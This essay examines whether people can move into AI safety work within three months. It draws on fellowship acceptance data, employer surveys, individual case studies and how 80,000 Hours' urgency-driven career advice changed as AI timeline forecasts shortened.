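1. Read or listen to a couple of dozen hours of basic material. The goal is for a specialist to come away from a 30-minute conversation thinking that you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. People in the field call this "context", and employers look for it because they want staff who share their goals.
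2. Try out skills in small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings. These are mainly for your own benefit, since they show which jobs you could do well.
3. Apply for fellowships and jobs, including a few that seem out of reach. Many employers set paid work tests, in which an unknown applicant can show skill directly.
4. Talk to people in the field. If one of them recommends you, the employer has an opinion it trusts and can spend less time assessing you.
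5. If you get no offers, do more side projects, with specific goals and regular feedback. They can show that you are able to do a job you have never held.
6. Publish what you make. Hiring managers may have only a few minutes for each application, and public work shows them how you think and that you take initiative.

The reading takes about seven weeks at the suggested half an hour a day, so anyone who wants to finish in three months has to do several steps at once.

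People disagree about the last step, writing in public. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) says people kept advising her to do it, but she doubts it is a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist. Ben West, who hires generalists (people who do management, operations, communications and similar work), shares her doubts. He would rather see applicants succeed at the work they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing.

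The adviser says almost everyone they advised who found work had followed these steps. But a newcomer can't infer from this how likely the steps are to lead to work. If 100 people followed them and only ten found work, the statement would still be true as long as very few others did. The adviser also concedes that people with little relevant experience may first need about a year in another job to build skills, which rules out a three-month move for people from many backgrounds.

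### The short programmes

Much of the preparation happens in courses and fellowships. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about how newcomers should prepare, and they mentioned BlueDot's online courses most often (*Survey results*, 2025). ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches programmers the machine learning they need for safety research. In SPAR, run by the non-profit Kairos, more than 300 participants do research under mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program are full-time research fellowships.

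| Programme | Length | Pay | What applicants need |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | 25–40 hours, in one week or part-time | None, but BlueDot offers grants to career changers | No experience for the introductory courses |
| ARENA | About five weeks, in London | Travel and housing | Good programming and some mathematics |
| SPAR | About three months, part-time and online | None | Essays, and an interview if a mentor is interested |
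| MATS | 12 weeks in summer 2026, in Berkeley or London | $15,000 and housing | Evidence of research or technical skill |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months | $3,850 a week | Strong Python, and the right to work in the US, UK or Canada |

BlueDot and MATS advertise these terms themselves. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists Anthropic's entry requirements and adds that applicants need no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives the stipend, which is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, so the mid-career engineer might lose little income during the fellowship.

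Getting in is the hard part. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126, or 5.7%, received offers. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest, and MATS used the grades to cut about 60% of those remaining. Mentors considered the 804 who were left and ranked 189, 63 of whom ended up on a waiting list.

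In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But a contributor to *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guesses that acceptance rates have stayed about the same for two years because programmes have grown as fast as interest in them.

Applicants can't infer their own odds from these rates, because people apply to several programmes and the strongest applicants receive several offers. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes a student who spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes and received three offers. SPAR took about 18% of its applicants that autumn. If SPAR had picked at random at that rate and the other six had each taken 5% at random, an applicant to all seven would have had less than a 1% chance of getting three or more offers. The student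 was probably a much stronger candidate than most, and people with such results are also more likely to write about them.

Selection is still noisy. MATS rejected the same student, while ERA, a fellowship that reportedly made offers to about 1% of applicants, accepted them. SPAR rejected the student by mistake and corrected the error only after two mentors asked what had happened.

### Where fellows go afterwards

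MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In the results by cohort from its 2025 alumni survey, about 95% of respondents were at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text gives a figure of 50–80% or more, and nobody has explained the difference. MATS warns that the results are biased in its favour, because people who are doing well are more likely to respond. The survey had 123 respondents, and MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 round.

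Even a complete survey would not show how much the fellowship helped, because MATS admits people who already have good prospects. Marius Hobbhahn says his organisation, Apollo Research, almost certainly would not exist without MATS, but he also did a PhD. A better test would follow the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list, much as Linos and her co-authors did for government fellowships.

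Anthropic says that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer from it. In an earlier advertisement, it put the figure at over 40%. Either the newer range includes at least one less successful cohort, or Anthropic is describing the same cohorts more cautiously. Some fellows wanted to work elsewhere, which lowers the figure, but Anthropic selects people who are interested in joining it, which raises it.

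BlueDot offers vaguer evidence, saying that many alumni of its technical course have moved from industry into safety jobs but not giving a rate. Zurek also cites Chris Clay's count of alumni from several fellowships, which again suggests that about 80% stay in the field. Clay gives reasons to doubt this figure, and Zurek thinks the true share for all such fellowships could well be lower.

The number of fellows is a reason to expect success rates to fall. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, she counted the AI safety and security vacancies listed on the 80,000 Hours job board over three years, an average of about 1,200 a year. That is up to two new fellows per vacancy, and many of the vacancies were not for junior researchers. The true ratio may be better, because some adverts lead to several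 hires and many jobs never appear on the board.

### How employers can be short of people and still reject most applicants

Employers mostly say they lack experienced people. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI safety. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk.

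Kairos argued in April 2026 that generalists had become scarcer than researchers. It then helped start the Generator Residency, which brought 27 generalists to Berkeley for three months that summer, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. That is few compared with the thousands of research fellows. Zurek finds that research managers and senior operations staff are especially hard to hire.

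The evidence of a shortage of communications staff is weaker. Outreach was among the main skills in 21% of the non-profit vacancies Zurek counted, but in only 7% of vacancies overall. Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications, replied to Marais that people had told her the field needed her skills, but she had not seen the bottleneck they described.

BlueDot, MATS, Kairos and 80,000 Hours exist partly to bring people into AI safety work, so they have some interest in reporting staff shortages. Employers' job advertisements do suggest that they want experienced people, though. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The count leaves out AI companies and unadvertised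 jobs.

One commenter on Marais's post objected that if demand for generalists were so great, people would not have to work unpaid for months to get a job. That is a fair objection to telling newcomers that the field needs "generalists", but an employer can be desperate for a particular kind of person and still have no use for most applicants. Zurek has heard that generalist vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's standard. For senior operations jobs, employers usually want both professional experience and commitment to reducing AI risk, but they mostly find people with only one of the two.

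Research organisations are selective in large part because new researchers need supervision. Suppose a senior researcher produces 3 units of work a year. A junior who would produce 0.5 units but take up 20% of the senior's time would bring their combined output to 2.9, less than the senior produces alone. A junior who would produce 1 unit and take up only 5% of the senior's time would bring it to 3.85. An organisation with plenty of money and work could therefore still be right to reject the first applicant and keep looking for someone like the second. Rejecting the first might still be a mistake in the long run, because future supervisors can only come from current juniors.

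Employers also have trouble telling these two applicants apart. Teichman found that the best evidence was having worked with the applicant, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Some employers thought even three months of a fellowship was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Applications are even less informative, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* notes that organisations must now sort through a growing number of them, some prepared with AI. A few employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them try out four to five times as many people but produce less research.

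### An engineer who switched in three months, and people who could not

In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, a software engineer in France describes leaving her job in 2023, expecting to need several years to build skills and contacts. Three months later she had a job organising international AI policy events, including a seminar for policymakers from around the Pacific.

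However, she had already spent two years in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities, where she volunteered for CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. She initially ignored the job advert because it was for an intern with event experience, but CeSIA's director, who knew her work, suggested that she apply. Her new employer told her that this recommendation was the main reason he hired her. He also needed someone immediately who spoke French and knew about AI safety, so she probably had few competitors. She could accept low pay because she had savings and unemployment benefits. Her case suggests that someone can find a job within three months after long preparation, but it is not evidence that a complete outsider could.

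A developer in Canada seemed better qualified. According to *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, the developer had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and about five years of full-time software experience before taking a master's degree at NPSIA, a graduate school of international affairs. The degree led to a government internship and regular contact with a senior official who wanted summaries of safety research. The developer then applied to every hiring organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report and for every government job that seemed related to technology policy. None offered an interview, and the developer gave up a year after the internship ended.

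People in government and AI research had called the developer extremely well qualified. In hindsight, the developer thought that Canada had few suitable jobs, that a summer in government did not amount to much policy experience, and that it had been a mistake to prepare carefully for interviews without a good plan for getting one.

Marais, a freelance web designer who decided to switch in late 2025, had a less conclusive result. She redesigned a website for one AI safety organisation and an events page for another, both unpaid, and took a BlueDot course. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid work in the field. Others who replied to her post described similar experiences, and one knew colleagues who might give up after a year or two.

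The engineer had a recommendation from someone who had watched her work, and the developer apparently did not. This difference fits what employers told Teichman. But Marais also volunteered, and after six months it had not led to a contract. Three accounts are too few to show how often either result occurs. 80,000 Hours could provide better evidence by reporting how many of its advisees try to switch and what share have jobs after three, six and twelve months.

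### Which jobs can people reach in months?

The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey support a narrower version of the three-month claim, in which a person can learn the AI safety part in months but needs to have the professional skill already. Several said that, except for technical research jobs, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach enough about AI safety to someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience also seems to be enough.

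| Job | Who could reach it in months | What usually takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Events, web design and other operations work | Someone with the skill and a good recommendation | Becoming known in the field without one |
| Policy staff | Someone with one to three years of policy experience | Learning how government works |
| Information security | An experienced security engineer | The security experience |
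| Research fellow | A strong programmer, if a programme has room | Research experience, for many applicants |
| Chief of staff or head of operations | A senior manager from another field | Learning to run an organisation |
| Building safety methods into an AI company's products | Mostly the company's own engineers | Experience with large software systems |
| Research lead | Almost nobody without research experience | Learning to choose good questions |

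Security may be the most promising route for the mid-career engineer if he has worked on it before. Information security was a main skill in 49% of the AI company vacancies that Zurek counted, compared with 37% for research, but few AI safety programmes teach it.

80,000 Hours describes grantmaking, or deciding which projects a funder should support, as a job people reach after building expertise elsewhere. But Julian Hazell went straight from graduate school to a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, and a colleague there says that even junior grantmakers can be useful. Zurek estimates that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, so few people can take this route in any year.

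A fellowship also takes longer than its official length, because most people have to wait for a place. If an applicant has a one-in-four chance in each round and there is a round every four months, she will be rejected three times on average and wait an extra year. The engineer can keep his job while he applies, so for most of that year he would give up little more than evenings and weekends. His plan to start applying for safety jobs before the end of 2027 is still realistic only if he gets a place soon.

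Junior technical jobs may also become scarcer. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years as AI took over more of that work. They gave those estimates before the forecasts of November 2026, which suggest the drop could come sooner.

### What newcomers have to learn on the job

A newcomer who goes into research without a PhD has to learn on the job how to choose questions and judge results, from supervisors who have little time. At one hour of mentoring a week, a fellow in a 12-week program gets 12 hours, while a PhD student gets about 240 hours over five years. The newcomer can catch up if their employer keeps providing a mentor, but senior researchers are in short supply, so continued mentoring is hard to count on.

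Fellowships teach some skills within months. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 alumni said the program had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Over 80% of fellows in one of Anthropic's earlier cohorts produced papers. Finishing a paper on a mentor's research agenda is good practice, but it does not show that the fellow could have set that agenda.

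AI tools make the gap in judgement more serious. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. A newcomer with good tools can therefore look productive before learning to recognise bad work, whether or not they have a degree.

Some skills are easier to learn at work than at university. Students don't have access to AI companies' largest software systems, and people learn how officials make decisions mainly by working with them. The Canadian developer gained contacts and a good knowledge of AI policy from a master's degree, but employers still wanted someone who had worked in government.

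The French engineer spent nine months preparing a high-level event with little supervision, and called it the hardest job of her life. She became good at planning events and much better at managing a difficult project alone, but improved only somewhat at policy research. She would advise her past self to accept the job only with a guaranteed amount of mentoring each week.

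## What career organisations and mentors advise, and how it has changed

Unlike the French engineer advising her past self, career advisers can't know how a job will turn out, and they often advise thousands of strangers at once. People in effective altruism usually send newcomers to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit named after the length of a typical career (about forty years at 2,000 hours a year). Over roughly a decade, its staff have gone from telling readers to prepare for a career peak in their forties to asking them to apply for jobs within four weeks.

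### A guide for a forty-year career

In its career guide in the late 2010s, 80,000 Hours told readers that they would probably have the most impact in their forties. It advised them to build broad, flexible skills first, because nobody could predict which problems and openings would matter most by then. Someone who was 22 in 2017 and took this advice will turn 40 in 2035. Ord gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving by the time she is 43. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive when she is 32.

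At the time, the advice did not conflict much with the forecasts. Ord recalls in his Forethought essay that before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people who spoke of "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years. A 22-year-old in 2017 would have been 32 to 42 by then, so aiming for their forties was already risky. But most forecasts were much later, and even around 2020 the average Metaculus forecast was about 50 years away.

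Staff, who had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, were also giving more urgent advice elsewhere. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd remembers a "mini call to action" in 2015 or 2016, after the founding of OpenAI, the publication of the book *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. He now almost wishes he had followed it. He kept building the effective altruism community instead, because the work suited his skills better and the community's members could move to whichever problem proved most pressing. This was a decent reason, though nearly anyone who likes their current job could give a similar one for staying.

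The annual report for 2017 went further and concluded that people should build narrow career capital for the problems that seemed most important at the time. This was close to the opposite of the guide's advice, but the guide stayed online unchanged. When a reader complained, staff apologised, said they had not had time to rewrite it, and put a note on the page.

### The bet of 2025

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping the world get through the arrival of AGI safely. Staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, though far from guaranteed. Five years earlier, most of them would have predicted a much later date. They also saw a chance to influence AI before laws and norms were set, and had too few writers to cover AI well alongside everything else. They said they were "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

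Much of this was a decision about how the organisation would use its own time, and its advice to individuals was milder. Staff suggested that readers check whether their work matched their best guess about timelines and whether it could produce results sooner. The staff still did not think that everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI.

One reader was excited about the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under another name, arguing that smaller projects could not quickly replace a careers site that had spent thirteen years improving and building trust. The reader added that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world would also need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecasts. Staff replied that they had considered a separate site and might still build one, but that the existing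 site did not reflect the urgency they felt. They agreed about nuclear and biological risks and said the new strategy included such work where it helped AI go better.

People who wanted advice about other problems could still read the old articles or go to organisations such as Probably Good, which covers many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, last updated in September 2026, still lists factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems in its menu, though AI careers now have their own heading beside the career guide.

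If this bet is wrong, a career organisation can recover from it more easily than its readers can. If AGI is still far off in 2030, 80,000 Hours can rewrite its articles, and its staff promised to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong. A student who turned down a PhD in 2025 could apply again in 2030, but would be five years older and might have a family to support.

### Todd's three scenarios

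Todd's book, published in May 2026, grew out of the old career guide. 80,000 Hours had decided to publish the guide because the text was nearly ready and there was a book deal. Some people joked that he should call it *8,000 Hours*, about four years of work. Most of the book teaches general methods for choosing a career, and Todd says his own guesses about AI are a fairly small part of it.

In an interview recorded on 7 May, Todd said he didn't know whether automated AI research would come soon (Qureshi, 2026). In February, he had been shocked when several of the forecasters he trusted most told him there could be a 10% chance of it happening that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had since put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

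So he planned around his three scenarios for when AI research would be automated. In the first, this happens within a couple of years, as the AI companies expect, and AGI follows by about 2030, possibly as early as 2028. In the second, bottlenecks that the companies have overlooked delay it until the early 2030s. In the third, computing power becomes too expensive, and automation comes only after a stall that could last decades.

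Todd left readers to judge how likely each scenario was. He said they should also ask how much more neglected the early scenario was, and how much they could still increase their own ability to help. He gave established people and students different dates to aim for because of that last question. He wanted more urgency than ten years ago, but did not think most people should act as if nothing after three years mattered.

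Some of his advice for students only makes sense in the slower scenarios, where they have many years of work ahead. He told those who could become consultants not to retrain as plumbers, because white-collar wages are still much higher and plumbers' wages might take a long time to overtake them. He advised them to look instead for white-collar work that is hard for AI, such as managing people or making decisions in messy situations. If the companies are right, a student may hardly have started such a job before AI can do most of it.

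### "I'm not going to hedge"

Less than seven months later, Luisa Rodriguez gave much more urgent advice on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She used to say "Yeah, maybe" when friends asked whether they should move into AI safety, partly because many of them were already saving children's lives or reducing animal suffering. Now she told listeners "I'm not going to hedge" and advised anyone who thought they could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. The text appeared in the newsletter on 30 November, according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026).

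Rodriguez addressed people who already thought superintelligence might be only a year or two away. If AI research speeds up as some experts expect, she said, the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, when AI companies have models that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control or switch off. She admitted there might be more time. She also asked people working on other important problems to pause that work, which she said was extremely painful to ask. She said they could return to it if humanity got through this period.

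Her account of what most needs doing comes from Claire Zabel, who thinks most people should be doing one of three things:

- influencing AI companies, as employees or as outside advocates
- influencing policy that can move very fast
- doing safety research that can pay off quickly

The examples include testing dangerous models at METR, Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute, campaigning for state laws with groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project, and telling the public what AI companies are doing. None involves a PhD followed by research, or ten years of promotions. Zabel also thinks that how people at leading AI companies speak out may matter more than anything else they do there.

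Claire Zabel runs the Short Timelines Special Projects team at Coefficient Giving. According to the organisation's page *Claire Zabel*, the team looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. Her priorities are therefore meant for a situation in which there is little time. Someone who thinks early arrival is likely can use them as they stand, but anyone else would first need to consider how likely it is before using them to plan a career.

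*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gave a similar but narrower list two weeks earlier. Its median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. For people without technical skills, Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies to slow down or pause within 6 to 12 months, or lobbying California to make them do so. The third choice is lobbying in Washington, but only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens in the next six months. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people already in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to produce results in that time. By that standard, many of the jobs a newcomer could find before Christmas would also be too slow.

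The mid-career engineer fits the appeal best, since he can test models and apply without resigning. The civil servant could look for a transfer to a government office that works directly on AI, which would preserve her chances of promotion. The undergraduate could apply for jobs and American PhDs in the same few weeks and delay choosing until she has offers.

### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez borrows an argument from Zabel about how much useful time is lost by waiting. If a year remains and switching takes three months, nine useful months are left, and waiting one month loses a ninth of them, or 11%. In general, with H months left and a switch that takes s months, a one-month delay loses 1 / (H − s) of the useful time.

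| Time left | Useful months after a three-month switch | Share lost by waiting a month | Rise in later output that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 11% | 12.5% |
| 18 months | 15 | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| 3 years | 33 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 117 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The person loses one month of work in every row. The percentage matters when waiting brings a benefit, such as a job that suits the person better. A month of careful searching makes up for the lost work if it raises later output by 1% when ten years are left, or by an eighth when one year is left.

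The undergraduate might need six months to finish her degree. With one year left, that delay would take up two-thirds of her useful time. With three years it would take up 18%, and with ten years only 5%, which is probably worth losing for a qualification that many employers still expect.

The 11% figure is correct only for someone who plans as if only a year certainly remains, and few people are certain of that. Suppose someone accepts Christiano's estimate of about a one in three chance that only a year remains, and expects to have three years otherwise. They have 25 useful months on average, and a month's delay loses 4% of them. If they expect ten years otherwise, the loss is 1.2%. Counting each month in the one-year case three times, because early work may have more leverage, raises these figures to 5.4% and 1.9%.

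The result also depends heavily on the assumption that switching takes three months. If it takes six, a person with one year left has six useful months, and each month of delay uses up 17% of them. If it takes a year, as it may for people who first need experience in another job, they have no useful months left, even if they start now. Those people have a good reason to change careers if AI may take longer than a year, but the one-year forecast doesn't give them one.

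Five days before the appeal, 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* suggested seven projects for people who couldn't change jobs but could still help. Wiblin, who wrote it, said that most people can't change jobs. His suggestions include telling friends and colleagues candidly about one's worries, which takes no retraining and may lead one of them to take a full-time job in the field.

### Did the advice follow the evidence?

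| When | What 80,000 Hours advised | Forecasts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s | Build flexible skills for a peak in your forties | "Short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years |
| 2025 | Consider AI work and plans that pay off sooner | Metaculus average about 5 years away; Erdil's median for automating remote work 2045 |
| May 2026 | Weigh three scenarios; more urgency for established people than for students | Clark: 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028; Ord's median for transformative AI 2038 |
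| November 2026 | Apply for several jobs before Christmas | AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; Christiano: one in three for superintelligence within a year |

Each change went in the same direction as the forecasts. The 2025 decision looks particularly well supported, because within a few years the Metaculus average had fallen from about 50 years to about 5, and staff called their conclusion plausible rather than certain. They may even have been slow, as they had ranked AI first since 2016.

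The change from May to November is harder to justify in full. Forecasters had important new evidence, above all METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic, which Rodriguez knew well, having devoted an episode to it on 12 November. This evidence was a good reason to give the earliest of Todd's scenarios more weight, but it did not rule out the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, surveyed that spring, still gave a median date of 2050 for AGI under their demanding definition. By Todd's method, a student should have moved her target date earlier and then checked again whether she could do more by training first. Instead, the appeal asked everyone who could help to act on the chance that 2027 is the last year that matters.

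Mood probably played some part. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, published on 17 November, that he was shortening his timelines again, and that an interview with Christiano had contributed. Rodriguez cites the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, who had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away but now suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. Patel's reason was at least partly separate. He thought AI research might soon change as quickly as mathematics just had. Even so, a subscriber who read the METR episode, Christiano's lecture and the appeal within three weeks could easily have overestimated how independent they were as evidence.

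Strong feelings are not evidence of bad reasoning, though. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year ought to be frightened, and a calm podcast would misrepresent their view. A better test is whether advisers would respond to evidence of longer timelines. If people are still doing most of the research at AI companies in 2028, advisers who follow the evidence should start recommending longer training again. In 2025, staff promised to identify signs that their strategy was failing. If they published such a list for 2027, listeners could check for those signs themselves.

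### What other advisers recommend

Kidd, at MATS, gives newcomers an exercise for comparing plans using their own estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Ord accepts that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI, but in his Forethought essay he suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody knows the full mix of work being done, and he asks career advisers to consider that mix.

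Ord's point matters more for a broadcaster than for a mentor. One person leaving a slow project for a fast one hardly changes the balance of the field, but if 80,000 Hours persuades a thousand people to do so, slow projects become more neglected and fast ones more crowded, so the thousandth person may do less good by switching than the first. Ord's list of slow but valuable work includes founding a research field, completing a PhD, and rising through the ranks in government. He also lists a major career change, which he says pays off only after a number of years, whereas Zabel's example allows three months.

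Ord's example of a new field is AI governance. About ten years ago, when he first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. If everyone concerned about AI in 2016 had worked only on what could produce results within a year, there would be far fewer policy specialists to hire today.

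He also warns that people who talk about AI risk, which includes career advisers, could lose credibility if years pass without the changes they spoke of. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, some listeners will remember that 80,000 Hours told them to hurry but forget that Rodriguez said there might be more time. They may then ignore the next appeal, even if it is better founded.

Coefficient Giving's staff disagree about how much to plan around short AI timelines. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, the organisation's new head of public policy, wants to build capable institutions quickly and have well-tested proposals ready, because nobody knows when major policy changes will become possible or who will hold power then. That requires lasting coalitions across both parties. Zabel would send a policy specialist to work on laws that can pass very quickly. Both approaches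 involve drafting proposals now, but someone following Watney would also build relationships that may not matter until the 2030s.

Some academics reject the premise that AI will soon replace people's work. One is Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who leads a team at Princeton that evaluates AI agents. In July 2026 he gave a keynote to machine learning researchers, which he published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he thinks now is the best time to build skills, especially judgement, taste and the ability to act independently. He said that someone who instead expects AI to replace all their work within a few years might sensibly try to get rich first, but he doesn't think any milestone a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

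Narayanan was talking about researchers' own prospects, not about how to prevent a catastrophe, and he spoke four months before METR's report. He also said that his general picture of AI holds unless something like AI improving itself causes a sudden break, which is what the November forecasters expect. A student who agrees with him about jobs could still worry about that break, and his advice on skills wouldn't help her judge how likely it is.

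### One message for people in different situations

A mentor who knows the civil servant can tell her to look for a transfer, but a podcast host can't tailor advice this way without knowing who is listening. In the late 2010s, staff at 80,000 Hours explained that they had to choose between giving useful advice to a large share of graduates and finding a small number of people for a few crucial jobs. They chose the second, partly because a few important career changes were easier to track than many small ones, and they knew this would make the site worse for other readers.

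The same difficulty is worse now that the message is urgent. A recent graduate with rent to pay may feel that she ought to spend three months on applications, though this is riskier for her than for someone with savings, experience and a partner's income. 80,000 Hours has tried to address groups separately. In October, Wiblin wrote to staff at AI companies, urging them to reconsider whether their current project was the best use of their position, and his November list was for people who couldn't switch. But people often hear only one message, which may not be the one meant for them.

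One reader told the organisation in the late 2010s that its website had left many friends demoralised, alienated and hopeless. Another thought that disappointing many people might still do the most good overall if it inspired one person to do vital work, but felt that a community also owes something to its members. Staff said they deeply regretted the harm. They also said nobody had shown that a large fraction of readers felt that way, and that many others had told them the advice made them more motivated and helped them find satisfying work.

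Backup plans caused a similar argument. The critic said that most people who aim for highly competitive jobs will end up on their backup plan, so advisers should say much more about it. Staff pointed to a planning tool that asked users to name a less competitive option and a last resort, such as moving in with parents, sleeping on a friend's sofa or going back to a summer job at a deli. The critic answered that many people have no such parents or friends, and that the deli might not hire them. Staff doubted that readers most needed advice on getting a deli job, but that misses the point, because people without family money can risk aiming for competitive jobs only if they have another way to pay the bills.

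### Success stories and funding

Public appeals tend to use success stories as examples. Rodriguez mentions Anca Florescu, who had about 15 years' experience in operations at an education company, and describes how her colleague Luca built a website to match people with AI safety jobs. Someone who had seen the site recommended him to 80,000 Hours, which hired him. Luca's story shows what employers notice, but not how often such projects lead to jobs.

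*stop applying and get to work* describes a full-time move into AI safety that began in March 2025, with about seven months spent mostly on unsuccessful applications for jobs and fellowships. It says that beginners can hardly get entry-level jobs because so many people now apply, and that someone with short timelines should stop practising applications and start doing useful work. This is almost the reverse of the Christmas appeal, though Rodriguez also recommends side projects. Like Luca's story, the conclusion rests on one person's experience.

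Advisers admit that the route is hard. Rodriguez warns that applicants may hear nothing back, and says her colleagues often see people drop out once they realise how much work a switch takes. When a reader objected that anyone outside the community could take an inordinately long time to build a good reputation, an 80,000 Hours adviser agreed that it can take time and recommended a colleague's three-month guide (Kasewa, in *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*). A person who believes only a year remains needs a more specific answer about how long it takes.

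Coefficient Giving helps to pay for the career advice, supplies the list of priorities and funds many of the employers. Rodriguez tells listeners that it is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she names. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking in those fields refers job seekers to the 80,000 Hours job board because the organisations Coefficient Giving funds are hiring.

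None of this shows that money changed the advice. Todd and his colleagues had ranked AI first for a decade, and Jurkovic's list points in a similar direction. Coefficient Giving also funds other approaches. Most of its AI teams plan across a range of dates, and Watney's work is meant to last. But if the funder is wrong about what the field needs, its mistake could affect both the jobs on offer and the advice about them. A listener who checks Rodriguez's list against the job board is therefore not consulting an independent source.

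The funder's spending supports part of the appeal. Its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It is giving the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three years, as Epoch roughly triples its capacity. This spending should create vacancies, but organisations need time to hire, and the funder says it most needs experienced people for its own team. The new money may therefore not help a beginner who applies before Christmas very much.

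Bad career advice mostly harms the people who follow it. 80,000 Hours keeps a public page of its mistakes, which few organisations do, and has apologised for confusing readers, but it can't restore a salary or PhD place that someone gave up on its advice. Critics have complained that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about those companies' past conduct. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours did warn that people can accidentally do a great deal of harm at AI companies. In November 2026 it was publishing advice on how to make trouble for those companies from inside, though employees who speak up may lose their jobs.

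80,000 Hours is well placed to learn how such advice turns out. Its AI advisor, a chatbot that Rodriguez recommends as the first step, asks people about their background, suggests jobs and helps them stick to their plan. With permission, staff could contact these users at the end of 2027, including those who gave up, and publish how many found work, how long it took and how many had left a job first.

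## What it costs to guess wrong in either direction

Someone who leaves a job or a degree because AI may arrive soon could be wrong, and would then have to manage without a degree, training or savings that would have been useful for a long time. Someone who spends years training because AI may take decades could also be wrong. They would never get to use the training, and the work they could have done in those years would be left undone.

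### The size of each mistake

The undergraduate's choice between starting work and a five-year PhD gives a rough idea of the scale. Suppose she achieves nothing useful during the PhD, but it multiplies her later output by 2.5. The credences are the base ones of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the units of work are the same as before.

| AI arrives in | Start work now | PhD first | Lost by choosing the worse plan |
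|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 years | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 years | 16 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Average | 7.8 | 9.25 | |

The PhD is better on average but worse at two of the three dates, which together have a 70% chance. So the undergraduate could make the right decision given what she knew and still probably regret it.

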